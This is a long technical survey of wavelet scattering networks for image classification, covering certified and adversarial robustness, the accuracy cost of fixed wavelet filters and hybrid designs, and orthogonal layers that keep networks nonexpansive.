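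Standardizing the features has the same effect. Oyallon and colleagues did this in one of their ImageNet networks, subtracting each scattering coefficient's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Dividing a coefficient by a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies its changes by 100. The standardized features are no longer nonexpansive, and a certificate must include the extra factor as part of the weights.

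The formula extends to trained networks if we also divide by the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last one. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) bounds this constant by the product of the layer norms, and a computer has checked the proof. The product overestimates the constant, which makes the radius too small by the same factor.

### How contraction brings classes together

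A nonexpansive map may shrink the distance between two images that should receive different labels. Let f belong to class a and h to class b, and suppose the classifier gets both right. The score difference between the classes is positive for f and negative for h, so from one image to the other it changes by the sum of the two margins. It cannot change by more than ‖w_a − w_b‖ ‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖. Dividing by the norm of the weight difference gives

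r(f) + r(h) ≤ ‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖.

The signals (4, 2, 6, 8) and (4, 6, 6, 8) from the worked example are 4 apart, but their features after two layers are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart. A linear classifier on the raw samples could certify a radius of 2 for each signal, while one on the features can certify at most 1.58 for each, or more for one and less for the other.

The loss of robustness can be far larger. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, analyse a task with only two images, a white dot and a black dot on grey. If grey is 0 and the dots are single pixels of value 1 and −1, the images are 2 apart, and a linear classifier can put its boundary at a distance of 1 from each. If the classifier must also give every circular shift of an image the same label, it can use only the average brightness. Subtracting 1/d from each of the d pixels then moves the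 white-dot image to the boundary, where the average is zero. This change has norm 1/√d, or about 0.03 for a 32 × 32 image. The same boundary arises in a two-layer convolutional network with infinitely many channels and a final average over all positions. Trained networks of ordinary width behaved similarly.

The black dot is the negative of the white one, so in a scattering network only the blurred image f ⋆ φ_J differs between them. With Bruna and Mallat's Gaussian window at 2^J = 8, the two blurred images are about 0.10 apart, so the two certified radii average at most 0.05. Each doubling of the window halves this bound.

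To test this on real data, Singla, Ge and colleagues trained networks on MNIST that differed only in how far each image wrapped around at its borders. With more wrapping, the share of predictions that survived a random shift rose from 18 to 98 percent, but the more shift-invariant networks were less robust to attacks. They found the same pattern among standard ImageNet networks, where AlexNet was the least consistent under shifts and the most robust of the convolutional networks. But those networks differ in many other ways, so the MNIST experiment is better evidence.

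Shift invariance does not always reduce robustness. The researchers also built classes of 50 patterns each and measured the average size of the smallest change that an attack needed. With random patterns, the average was 0.033 for a shift-invariant network and 0.113 for a fully connected one. With sine and cosine waves, the shift-invariant network was more robust, at 0.272 compared with 0.129. A shifted sine wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, which already belong to the same class, so shift invariance does not bring that class closer to the other one. The shifts of a random pattern spread in every direction, so they can bring the classes closer together.

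### Too much invariance

Sometimes a small change to an input should change its label, and a classifier whose output stays the same makes a mistake. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call such changed inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. To find them, they trained an invertible network whose output has as many values as the image. The first 1,000 values are the scores of the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but received exactly the class probabilities of the first. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary 152-layer ResNet.

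Oyallon and colleagues searched for images that had the same scattering coefficients as a given photograph, 256 pixels across. Up to J = 4, the search recovered the photograph well. At J = 5 and 6, the coefficients matched almost perfectly, but several corners and borders were wrong or missing. At J = 7, only some of the textures survived. If the label depends on one of those corners, no classifier using these features can reliably predict it, however stable the features are.

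A classifier can also be certified robust to changes that should alter its answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined an MNIST classifier with a proof that, for 87 percent of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so such changes can turn one digit into another. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit, and 40 people labelled the results. For 88 percent of the edited digits, at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new label. The classifier's answers matched the human labels on only 12 percent of them. On 100 digits altered by a program, its answers matched the human labels on 63 percent and the original labels on 96 percent.

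The proof is correct, but it guarantees the old label even when the change to the image has made that label wrong. A smaller radius would not fully solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of norm 19, and found that random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size misses the pineapple, but if it responds to some of them, it may also respond to noise.

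### Attacks on scattering features

Oyallon and colleagues attacked a linear classifier on scattering features with J = 4, which labels 17.4 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. They computed how each pixel affects the score of a chosen wrong class, shifted every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises that score, and looked for the smallest ε that changed the classifier's answer. In their example, ε = 0.15 changes the label from tiger cat to magnetic compass. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is almost five times the usual limit of 8/255. They give no success rate, so the experiment does not measure how vulnerable the classifier is. But one example is enough to support their conclusion that a nonexpansive representation does not by itself make a linear classifier robust.

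Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, ran a larger test on CIFAR-10. They started with the VOneBlock, a fixed first layer of Gabor filters whose properties are based on measurements of the macaque visual cortex. It adds random noise to its outputs, as neurons do. An earlier study had found that networks with this layer were about as robust as adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images, but it used attacks one sixteenth as strong as usual. Su and Kempe used the usual strength, 8/255. They also replaced the VOneBlock with a scattering transform at J = 2, followed by Gaussian noise of constant strength and a small trained network.

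They used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 small steps that each increase the classifier's error, and trims the change to the permitted size after each step. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, some of which need no gradients. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| First layer and noise | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
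|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, no noise | 76.44 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Scattering, noise 0.1 | 56.27 | 20.74 | 39.75 |
| Scattering, noise 0.15 | 50.83 | 24.03 | 41.43 |
| Scattering, noise 0.2 | 46.12 | 24.84 | 39.88 |
| VOneBlock, neuron-like noise | 58.66 | 9.47 | 27.57 |
| VOneBlock, no noise | 64.42 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Learned filters, adversarial training | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

Without noise, the nonexpansive features gave no protection. A single-step attack left 6 percent of the answers correct, and a twenty-step attack left almost none. This difference is also a reason not to rely on single-step tests.

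AutoAttack should be the harder test, yet every noisy network scored higher under it than under PGD. A network is not robust on an image if PGD can make it misclassify that image, so the lower score is the better estimate, and the true robustness may be lower still. By that estimate, scattering with noise reaches at most 24.84 percent, slightly below the 26.18 percent for adversarial training, and it is also less accurate on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network has only three convolutional layers, so it is a weak example of adversarial training.

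Scattering beats the VOneBlock at similar ordinary accuracy, with 20.74 percent accuracy under PGD against 9.47 percent. It is less clear that the wavelets explain the difference. Su and Kempe also gave both front ends the same constant noise, and the VOneBlock then had almost no robustness. But noise of strength 0.35 lowered the VOneBlock network's ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point and the scattering network's by 40, so the noise was far stronger relative to the scattering features than to the VOneBlock's.

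### What the noise does

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that, in networks with the VOneBlock, the noisy responses to different images overlap heavily, and an attack does not push the response to an image beyond the range that noise already produces. The noise therefore hides the small changes an attack causes. Training with noise may also lead the later layers to keep larger margins. Su and Kempe's noise-free networks had no noise during training either, so their results do not separate the two effects.

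Noise can provide a guarantee if the network takes a majority vote over many random draws, which is called randomized smoothing. If the features carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15 and one class wins 99 percent of the draws, a standard theorem guarantees that moving the features by less than 0.35 cannot change the vote. If the features are also nonexpansive, the same bound holds for changes to the pixels. The attacks on CIFAR-10 are allowed to move an image by up to 1.74, five times as far, so even a 99 percent vote would not certify the accuracies in the table.

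The only evidence for those figures comes from attacks, which randomness makes less reliable. Each gradient is computed with a different draw of the noise, so it may not help the attack on the next draw. Attackers usually compensate by averaging several gradients, and Su and Kempe averaged ten at each PGD step. In a test of another randomized defence, *DRIFT* (2025), increasing the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered the measured accuracy by about 19 percentage points at 8/255, and increasing it from 10 to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6 points.

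More averaging may not be enough. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared the perturbations that attacks find under different random draws and measured a mean correlation of only 0.08. An attack that works well against one draw may therefore fail against the next even if the classifier is not robust. But randomness helps an attacker who can keep trying. If an attack succeeds on one draw in ten, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 88 percent.

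In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recommend avoiding randomness in defences where possible. They present evidence that deterministic defences are easier to evaluate and that removing randomness does not weaken a defence that is truly robust. This suggests testing the scattering network by training it with noise, then switching the noise off and attacking it again.

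AutoAttack can overestimate robustness for other reasons too. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a trained front end that made a classifier look robust because its gradients had become uninformative. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a defence with a high AutoAttack score was not highly robust in the worst case. More recent evaluations of randomized defences therefore add checks. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) increases the number of attack steps, uses a gradient-free attack and tests adversarial examples made for a different network.

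Scattering features can also help detect attacks. *Hierarchical Invariance for Robust and Interpretable Vision Tasks at Larger Scales* (2024) trained detectors on ImageNet photographs, with 5,000 clean and 5,000 altered images for each of six attack methods. Plain wavelet features with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 83 percent, and scattering features scored similarly. The perturbations therefore change the features detectably, but an object classifier may still mislabel the altered images.

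### What each kind of stability implies

Stability to added perturbations does not imply stability to deformations, since raw pixels have only the first. The converse also fails, as the maximum brightness of a continuous image shows. It is stable to deformations because it does not change when the image shifts or bends. But adding a bright spike can raise it by 1, even if the spike is narrow enough to have an arbitrarily small norm. The maximum brightness therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant.

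Each property protects decisions only in combination with a margin, and only against its own kind of change. For deformations with no overall shift, the argument for the certified radius gives a limit of

‖∇τ‖∞ < r(f) / (C ‖f‖),

where C is the constant in the deformation bound. A uniformly grey CIFAR-10 picture with all values at 0.5 has norm 27.7. For an image of this norm and a radius of 0.025, the limit is a distortion of about 0.1 percent even if C is 1, and for scattering nobody knows the value of C.

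A certificate for added perturbations covers a deformation only if the deformation changes the pixels by less than the certificate's radius. Stretching the white bar by a fraction s changes the pixels by a distance of √s, so a radius of 0.025 covers stretches up to 0.06 percent. Conversely, a guarantee against deformations does not limit the effect of a pattern added to a uniformly grey image, because no deformation changes that image.

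A classifier can make robust decisions without stable features. It can give zero weight to every unstable coefficient, and adversarial training can produce some robustness without any useful bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The two kinds of robustness can even conflict. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that one nearly rules out the other in an artificial task where one pixel predicts the label well and many others predict it weakly. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel resists small changes to all pixel values. But an adversary who may shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move that pixel to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring all 49 positions and using only the weak pixels, but then small changes to many pixels can flip its decision.

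Real images may not behave like this task, so each kind of robustness has to be tested separately. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that gradient methods, which work well for added perturbations, do not reliably find the most harmful rotations and shifts.

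## How much accuracy do fixed wavelet filters cost, and what must be learned to regain it?

Using fixed wavelet filters instead of learned ones doesn't reduce accuracy on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, however, a linear classifier on scattering features labels about a quarter of the photographs correctly, compared with 70 percent for a fairly small trained network. The two tasks differ in what varies within a class. Handwritten threes are roughly shifted and bent copies of each other, and these deformations change scattering features only slightly. Photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting and background, so a small deformation can't turn one into another.

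### Digits and textures

Bruna and Mallat classified digits with a method that relies on deformation stability. A small deformation changes scattering features almost linearly, so the features of slightly deformed copies of a digit lie close to a flat space of low dimension. For each digit, the method defines this space by the average feature vector and the d directions in which the features vary most. It assigns a new image to the digit whose space is closest to the image's features. The best d was 5 with 300 training images and 140 with 40,000.

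With 300 training images, this classifier mislabelled 4.7 percent of the MNIST test digits, compared with 7.2 percent for a convolutional network of the time. With 5,000 images the error rates were 1.0 and 1.5 percent, and with 10,000 the two methods had equal error rates. With all 60,000 images, a support vector machine on scattering features had an error rate of 0.43 percent and the network 0.53 percent. The difference is only 10 mistakes on 10,000 test digits, which is too small to rank the methods. The gap was much wider for randomly rotated digits, where the error rate was 4.4 percent with scattering features and 8.8 percent for the network.

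Textures suit scattering for a different reason. The position of a thread or grain hardly matters, so the averaging window can be as wide as the image. For digits, the best window was 8 pixels, about the largest displacement between two versions of a digit. On CUReT, which contains photographs of 61 materials under varying light and from varying angles, Bruna and Mallat reached an error rate of 0.2 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the best earlier method they cite. CUReT is not a hard test, though, since a plain averaged Fourier spectrum already reached 1 percent.

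KTH-TIPS2 is harder, with 11 materials and only 1,188 training images. In *Parametric Scattering Networks*, a linear classifier on fixed scattering features labelled 66.2 percent of the test images correctly. A wide residual network (one with many channels per layer) trained from scratch on the same images reached 51.2 percent, and a 50-layer ResNet trained from scratch reached 45.0 percent.

### Photographs of objects

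On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier is about as accurate with fixed scattering features as with one layer of trained filters. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) reports that a linear classifier labels 39.5 percent of the images correctly from raw pixels, 72.3 percent from scattering features, and 73.5 percent from the output of a single layer of filters trained on patches eight pixels wide.

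The published ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on scattering features depends on the set-up. Oyallon and colleagues report 17.4 percent. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, report 26.1 percent with a variant that keeps four phases of each first-order response, which raises the number of channels from 1,251 to 1,539. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, report 27.0 percent.

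Comparing fixed and trained features with the same kind of classifier gives a cleaner measure of the accuracy lost to fixed filters. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues got 42.0 percent accuracy from scattering features with AlexNet's classifier, which has two hidden layers. AlexNet itself, a 2012 network with trained filters, reaches 56.5 percent, which is 14.5 percentage points higher. The researchers attribute the gap to clutter and to differences in the structure of objects, which averaging over shifts and bends cannot remove.

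### Wavelets over angle

After the first modulus, a standard scattering network processes each channel separately. With eight orientations, the first-order responses at one point and scale form a list of eight numbers. An edge produces one peak in this list and a corner produces two, but a filter applied to a single orientation's map cannot compare them.

In *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, Oyallon and Mallat (2014) therefore also filtered along the list. Their second wavelet is the product of a wavelet in space and a wavelet in angle. Rotating the image by 22.5 degrees moves every number one place along the list, so the wavelet in angle handles rotations much as an ordinary wavelet handles shifts.

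Extending a scattering network's fixed wavelet filters to account for rotation raised its accuracy from 80.3 to 81.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 70.0 to 74.5 percent on Caltech-101. Oyallon and Mallat suggest that rotation matters more for Caltech-101 because its images are larger, so a rotation moves their pixels further. Selecting the most useful features for each class raised accuracy to 82.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 79.9 percent on Caltech-101. Trained networks of the same period reached 91.8 and 91.4 percent, respectively.

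This change preserves both kinds of stability, because the new filters are also nonexpansive and stable to deformations. But the classifier receives the logarithm of each feature. Since the logarithm has slope 1/x at x, a tiny change to a coefficient near zero can become a large one, and the classifier's inputs have no finite Lipschitz constant unless one imposes a positive lower bound on the coefficients.

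*Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) reports that adding a third layer of fixed wavelets did not lower the error on the Caltech photographs, and concludes that filters from the third layer onwards seem to need training.

### A trained network on top

Oyallon and colleagues kept the scattering transform fixed and trained further layers on its output. In one version, these layers are 1×1 convolutions, which compute weighted sums of the channels at each position without combining neighbouring positions. Each position describes a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Three such layers, followed by fully connected ones, reached 57.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, matching AlexNet. The scattering features therefore contain the information needed for AlexNet's accuracy, but a linear classifier cannot extract it.

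The first of the 1×1 layers mostly averages over neighbouring orientations, which makes its output less sensitive to small local rotations. When the researchers took the Fourier transform of its weights over the angle and set 80 percent of the resulting coefficients to zero, accuracy fell by only about 2 points without retraining.

One hybrid network applies a scattering transform with J = 3, followed by a ten-layer residual network. It reached 68.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.9 percent for an 18-layer ResNet with a similar number of weights. A similar hybrid reached 93.1 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0 percent for the best wide residual network. Part of the CIFAR-10 gap may come from training recipes, which other researchers had optimized for networks that learn directly from pixels.

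The hybrids also need less memory, because scattering shrinks the image before it reaches the trained layers. *Parametric Scattering Networks* reports that, for images 128 pixels across, a hybrid uses 3.3 gigabytes and processes 115 images per second in training, while a wide residual network uses 61.1 gigabytes and processes 31 images per second.

The guarantee now covers only the front end, since nothing keeps the norms of the trained layers small. Oyallon and colleagues also took a hybrid with 91.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, replaced its scattering transform with five trained convolutional layers, and left the later layers as they were. Accuracy dropped by about one point, and the front end lost its guarantee.

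### Few labelled examples

Fixed filters should help most when there are too few labelled images to learn good filters. Oyallon and colleagues tested this on small subsets of CIFAR-10, and *Parametric Scattering Networks* repeated the test with AutoAugment, a preset series of random changes to the training images. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Training images | Hybrid, 2018 | Wide residual network, 2018 | Hybrid, 2021 | Wide residual network, 2021 |
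|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 43.2 | 38.8 |
| 500 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 61.7 | 63.0 |
| 1,000 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| 50,000 | 93.1 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 96.8 |

With 500 images, the hybrid was 8 points ahead of the fully trained network in 2018 and slightly behind it in 2021. Better augmentation helped the fully trained network more, which suggests that scattering and augmentation partly provide the same information, namely that small geometric changes don't affect the label. The hybrid kept a clear lead only with 100 images.

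On other images, hybrids keep their lead with larger training sets. Trained on 1,000 chest X-rays, a hybrid with fixed wavelets detected COVID-19 with 91.9 percent accuracy, against 88.8 percent for the wide residual network. On STL-10, which has larger photographs, Oyallon and colleagues reached 76.0 percent from 1,000 labelled images, while the best purely supervised network they cite reached 70.1 percent. *Efficient Convolutional Network Learning using Parametric Log based Dual-Tree Wavelet ScatterNet* (2017) found the same pattern with a different family of wavelets. Its hybrid had lower error on small collections, had similar error on large ones, and trained faster on both.

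None of these comparisons includes a network pretrained on other images, which most people would now use for a small collection of photographs. The Caltech-101 result gives an idea of the difference: with 30 training images per class, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 91.4 percent accuracy and scattering reached 79.9 percent. Fixed wavelets are more attractive for data unlike any large labelled collection, such as the maps of interstellar hydrogen, where researchers also want to know what each coefficient measures.

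### Training the shape of the wavelets

If the fixed wavelets were limiting accuracy, training them should improve it. A Morlet wavelet has four adjustable parameters: its width, frequency, orientation and aspect ratio. *Parametric Scattering Networks* trains them separately for each wavelet. With two scales and eight orientations, that makes 64 parameters for 16 wavelets.

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, training the wavelet parameters raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 65.6 to 69.6 percent. The fixed baseline is lower here than in other papers because the training set-up differs. With a wide residual network on top, accuracy rose from 92.3 to 93.6 percent. Training every pixel of the filters instead gave the linear classifier 64.5 percent, less than fixed wavelets. The trained wavelets became more selective about orientation for objects and X-rays, which suits edge detection,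 and less selective for textures.

The trained wavelets no longer form a Parseval filter bank, so the proof that scattering is nonexpansive fails. This is easy to fix by summing the filters' squared frequency responses at each frequency and dividing every filter by the square root of the largest sum. The deformation bound is harder to restore with a useful constant, since the filters are no longer scaled copies of one wavelet. When the researchers slightly rotated, sheared and rescaled a chest X-ray, trained and fixed features changed by similar amounts, but this test covered only particular deformations and does not establish a bound.

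### A learned dictionary

Zarka, Thiry and colleagues looked for a trained component simple enough to analyse. At each position, they compress the scattering features to a vector β of 256 numbers and approximate it by a sum of a few columns from a learned matrix D, called a dictionary, which has 2,048 columns. The weights of the columns form a code α, the non-negative vector that minimizes

½ ‖Dα − β‖² + λ ‖α‖₁,

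where ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the weights. The second term makes most weights exactly zero, and only about 4 percent of them, or 80 columns, remain in use. Twelve ReLU layers that all share the matrix D compute the code. Training sets D, λ, the compression and the classifier together.

With the same type of classifier as before, the code raised ImageNet accuracy from 42.0 to 59.2 percent, above AlexNet's 56.5 percent. With a linear classifier, accuracy rose from 26.1 to 51.6 percent. The approximation Dα differs from β by about half of β's norm, and Zarka and colleagues interpret the discarded part as clutter.

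How much of the guarantee remains depends on whether the classifier receives the approximation Dα or the code α. The map from β to Dα is nonexpansive. At the exact minimum, β − Dα is the nearest point to β in the convex set of vectors whose dot product with every column of D is at most λ, and subtracting from each vector its nearest point in a convex set never increases the distance between vectors. The code α has no such bound, because a tiny change in β can swap the weights of two nearly parallel columns.

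Accuracy rises as this property weakens. The network reached 56.9 percent with the approximation, 59.2 percent with the code, and 62.8 percent when training could also adjust a second matrix in the twelve layers, but those layers then no longer computed the minimum at all. Every version also standardizes and compresses the features before coding them, and a complete bound would have to include those steps.

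### Mixing channels between the wavelets

The dictionary combines channels only after scattering has finished. *A Learnable ScatterNet* (Cotter and Kingsbury, 2019) instead learns to combine them between scattering orders. Its layer computes a blurred map and six wavelet moduli for every input channel, and each output channel is a trained weighted sum of all these maps. The next wavelets can therefore act on a combination of orientations or colours, which a standard scattering network never forms.

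In networks with four trained convolutional layers on top, mixing raised accuracy from 89.4 to 91.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 67.0 to 70.7 percent on CIFAR-100, while the number of weights grew only from 2.6 to 2.7 million. Adding a small trained convolution before the first wavelets raised accuracy further, to 93.0 and 73.5 percent. This may be because the added layer can combine red, green and blue before the first modulus.

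Mixing does not invalidate the deformation proof, because it takes the same weighted sum at every point, so mixing before or after deforming gives the same result. The only new requirement is a nonexpansive mixing matrix, one whose largest singular value is at most 1. Cotter and Kingsbury point out that Mallat's bound then carries over. Their training recipe penalizes large weights in the ordinary way but does not enforce this condition. The convolution in front is a trained spatial filter, so it also adds its own commutator.

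Guth and colleagues went furthest in separating the two roles. Their network alternates trained mixing matrices P_j with fixed wavelet filters W and a modulus:

x_{j+1} = |W P_j x_j|.

The scattering network with learned channel mixing has no trained spatial filters or thresholds. With a linear classifier, it reached 64.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 27.0 percent for scattering without mixing. On CIFAR-10, mixing raised accuracy from 72.3 to 88.3 percent.

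They then added a skip connection, which passes on the wavelet responses W P_j x_j alongside their moduli, so that the next matrix can use either. This brought accuracy to 69.9 percent on ImageNet and 92.3 percent on CIFAR-10. A trained 18-layer ResNet reaches 69.8 percent on ImageNet, and a trained 20-layer ResNet reaches 91.2 percent on CIFAR-10.

Without skip connections, the network is nonexpansive if every P_j is, and the deformation argument also holds for a fixed number of layers. But the architecture does not limit the norms of these matrices. If each of eleven had norm 2, the product bound would be 2,048. Skip connections can increase the bound by a further factor of up to √2 per layer, or about 45 over eleven layers, because they pass the same signal on twice. They also let several filters act in a row with no modulus between them. Together, these filters can form a single filter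 with a narrow frequency band, the kind that a slight stretch affects most.

In their 2020 paper, Zarka and colleagues had already matched the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on both collections with mixing matrices that almost exactly preserve the length of every vector. Training pushes each matrix towards a tight frame and keeps its singular values between 0.99 and 1.01, so ten such matrices in a row could stretch a distance by at most about 10 percent. This bound does not cover the whole network, which also contains trained projections and a feature normalization that can amplify small changes. The result does suggest that mixing matrices can be useful without having large norms.

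### Discarding the phase

The 2020 network also applies soft thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount λ and sets smaller values to zero. This step removes small and noisy responses, but Guth and colleagues found that it does not account for much of the accuracy. Their network without thresholds was just as accurate, and accuracy fell considerably when they replaced the modulus with soft thresholding and trained the thresholds.

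For example, suppose a wavelet response is 1 or −1 with equal probability for images of one class, and 3 or −3 for images of another, with the sign depending only on the pattern's position. Both classes have an average of zero, so no linear classifier can separate them. The absolute value turns the responses into 1 and 3, which are easy to separate. Soft thresholding with λ = 1 turns them into 0 and ±2, so both averages are still zero. Any other odd function, meaning one with f(−x) = −f(x), also leaves both averages at zero.

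The phase of a complex wavelet coefficient plays the same role as the sign of a real one. If an object can appear anywhere within a small region, the phase is close to random and the average response is close to zero for every class, so a linear classifier needs the modulus.

Ordinary networks can also approximate the modulus with ReLUs. The modulus equals half the integral of ReLU outputs over all phases of the filter, and four evenly spaced phases give between 0.79 and 1.11 times the right value. Filters that differ mainly in phase appear in the first layers of trained networks. The modulus, which makes scattering features stable to shifts, may therefore also explain much of what ReLUs do in trained classifiers.

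The gain from skip connections shows that discarding all phase removes useful information about where things are. This information matters more in dense prediction, where a network must produce a value for every pixel. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) keeps phase maps alongside the amplitude maps and finds that the phase maps follow the geometry of each image more sharply. Keeping phase weakens the stability guarantee, because small shifts in the image change the phase, and where the response is close to zero, a tiny disturbance can change it by any amount.

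### Which ingredient was missing?

The table compares the main systems' accuracy in percent. For the fully trained networks, the year is the year of the design.

| System | Year | Trained part | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering over space and angle | 2014 | Feature selection, classifier | 82.3 | – | Oyallon and Mallat |
| Scattering, then 1×1 layers | 2018 | All layers after scattering | – | 57.0 | Oyallon and colleagues |
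| Scattering, then a residual network | 2018 | All layers after scattering | 93.1 | 68.7 | Oyallon and colleagues |
| Scattering, then a dictionary | 2019 | Compression, dictionary, classifier | – | 59.2 | Zarka and colleagues |
| Mixing between orders | 2019 | Mixing, four later layers | 91.1 | – | Cotter and Kingsbury |
| Trained wavelet shapes | 2021 | Wavelet shapes, all later layers | 93.6 | – | *Parametric Scattering Networks* |
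| Scattering, linear classifier | 2021 | Classifier | 72.3 | 27.0 | Guth and colleagues |
| Fixed wavelets with mixing | 2021 | Mixing, classifier | 88.3 | 64.1 | Guth and colleagues |
| The same with skip connections | 2021 | Mixing, classifier | 92.3 | 69.9 | Guth and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Everything | – | 56.9 | Oyallon and colleagues |
| ResNet (20 and 18 layers) | 2015 | Everything | 91.2 | 69.8 | Guth and colleagues |
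| Wide residual network | 2016 | Everything | 96.8 | – | *Parametric Scattering Networks* |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | Everything | – | 84.1 | Shifman and Weiss |

Channel mixing accounts for most of the recovered accuracy, adding 37 points on ImageNet with the spatial filters and the modulus unchanged. Its placement also seems to matter. A network with 1×1 layers after a finished scattering transform reached 57.0 percent, while one that mixed channels between wavelet layers reached 64.1 percent with only a linear classifier at the end. Mixing also makes depth more useful, because each layer can apply wavelets to a new combination of channels. In a standard scattering network, third-order paths carry little energy and add little accuracy.

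Trained spatial filters look much less important. Adjusting the wavelets' shapes gained 1 to 4 points of accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 set, and adding a small trained convolution in front gained about 2. The modulus was already adequate, provided that some of the phase can bypass it.

This conclusion holds for accuracies up to that of an 18-layer ResNet. Wide residual networks are about 3 points ahead of the best hybrid on CIFAR-10, and DINOv2 is 14 points ahead on ImageNet, though it uses a far larger training set and a different architecture. None of these studies trained a fixed-wavelet network at that scale, so the remaining gap could come from the filters, the data or the size of the network.

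## Can a network be trained with a guarantee from the start, and at what cost?

Ordinary training can let the weights grow until the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is too large to give a useful guarantee. To avoid this, researchers mainly either build each layer so that it never increases distances, whatever weights it learns, or leave the network as it is and use randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

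### Layers that preserve distances

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors, so it preserves every distance. Parseval networks, a 2017 design that Brau and colleagues review, add to the training loss a penalty that grows as a weight matrix W gets further from orthogonal. Because training also minimizes the classification loss, the matrices end up only close to orthogonal and the Lipschitz bound is not strict. Most later methods compute W from free parameters with a formula that keeps the layer nonexpansive for any parameter values.

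Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and training can change V freely. The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of V span. W therefore reverses the part of the vector inside that space and leaves the rest alone, which does not change the vector's length. If V is the single column (1, 2), for example, then W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It turns (1, 2) into (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1), which is perpendicular to V, unchanged.

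For a convolution, it is not enough to give the filter weights norm 1. The filter (1/√2, 1/√2) has norm 1, but it multiplies a constant signal by √2. Lai and colleagues therefore apply their formula separately at each frequency:

1. They pad the input and the trainable filters V with zeros to a common size.
2. They take the Fourier transform of both. At each frequency, the input is now a vector with one entry per channel, and V is a matrix.
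3. They put that matrix into the formula, with the complex conjugate transpose in place of the ordinary one, and obtain an orthogonal (strictly, unitary) matrix for that frequency.
4. They multiply the input vector by this matrix.
5. They transform the result back and cut off the padding, which can shorten distances but not lengthen them.

Every matrix in step 4 preserves the energy at its frequency, which serves the same purpose as the Littlewood–Paley condition in a scattering network, but training can still choose the filters, within limits. If V has as many independent columns as rows, W only flips the sign of its input, so Lai and colleagues use half as many columns as rows. One such layer cannot perform a quarter turn, but two reflections in a row can. Deep networks with these layers were about as accurate as networks with more general orthogonal layers.

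The formula is exact apart from rounding error. Some competing methods approximate an infinite series or a matrix square root in a limited number of steps, so their layers can slightly exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### Why these networks avoid the ReLU

A ReLU often shrinks distances, and a nonexpansive network cannot stretch them again. Suppose a network should compute |x|. An orthogonal first layer can turn x into the pair (x, −x)/√2. A ReLU keeps the positive entry, which is |x|/√2, and sets the other to zero. A final layer that has weights of norm 1 and treats both signs alike can then produce only |x|/2. This is half the intended slope, so the margins are also halved.

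The MaxMin function avoids this by sorting the two entries instead of deleting one. It outputs (|x|, −|x|)/√2, which the weights (1, −1)/√2 map to |x|.

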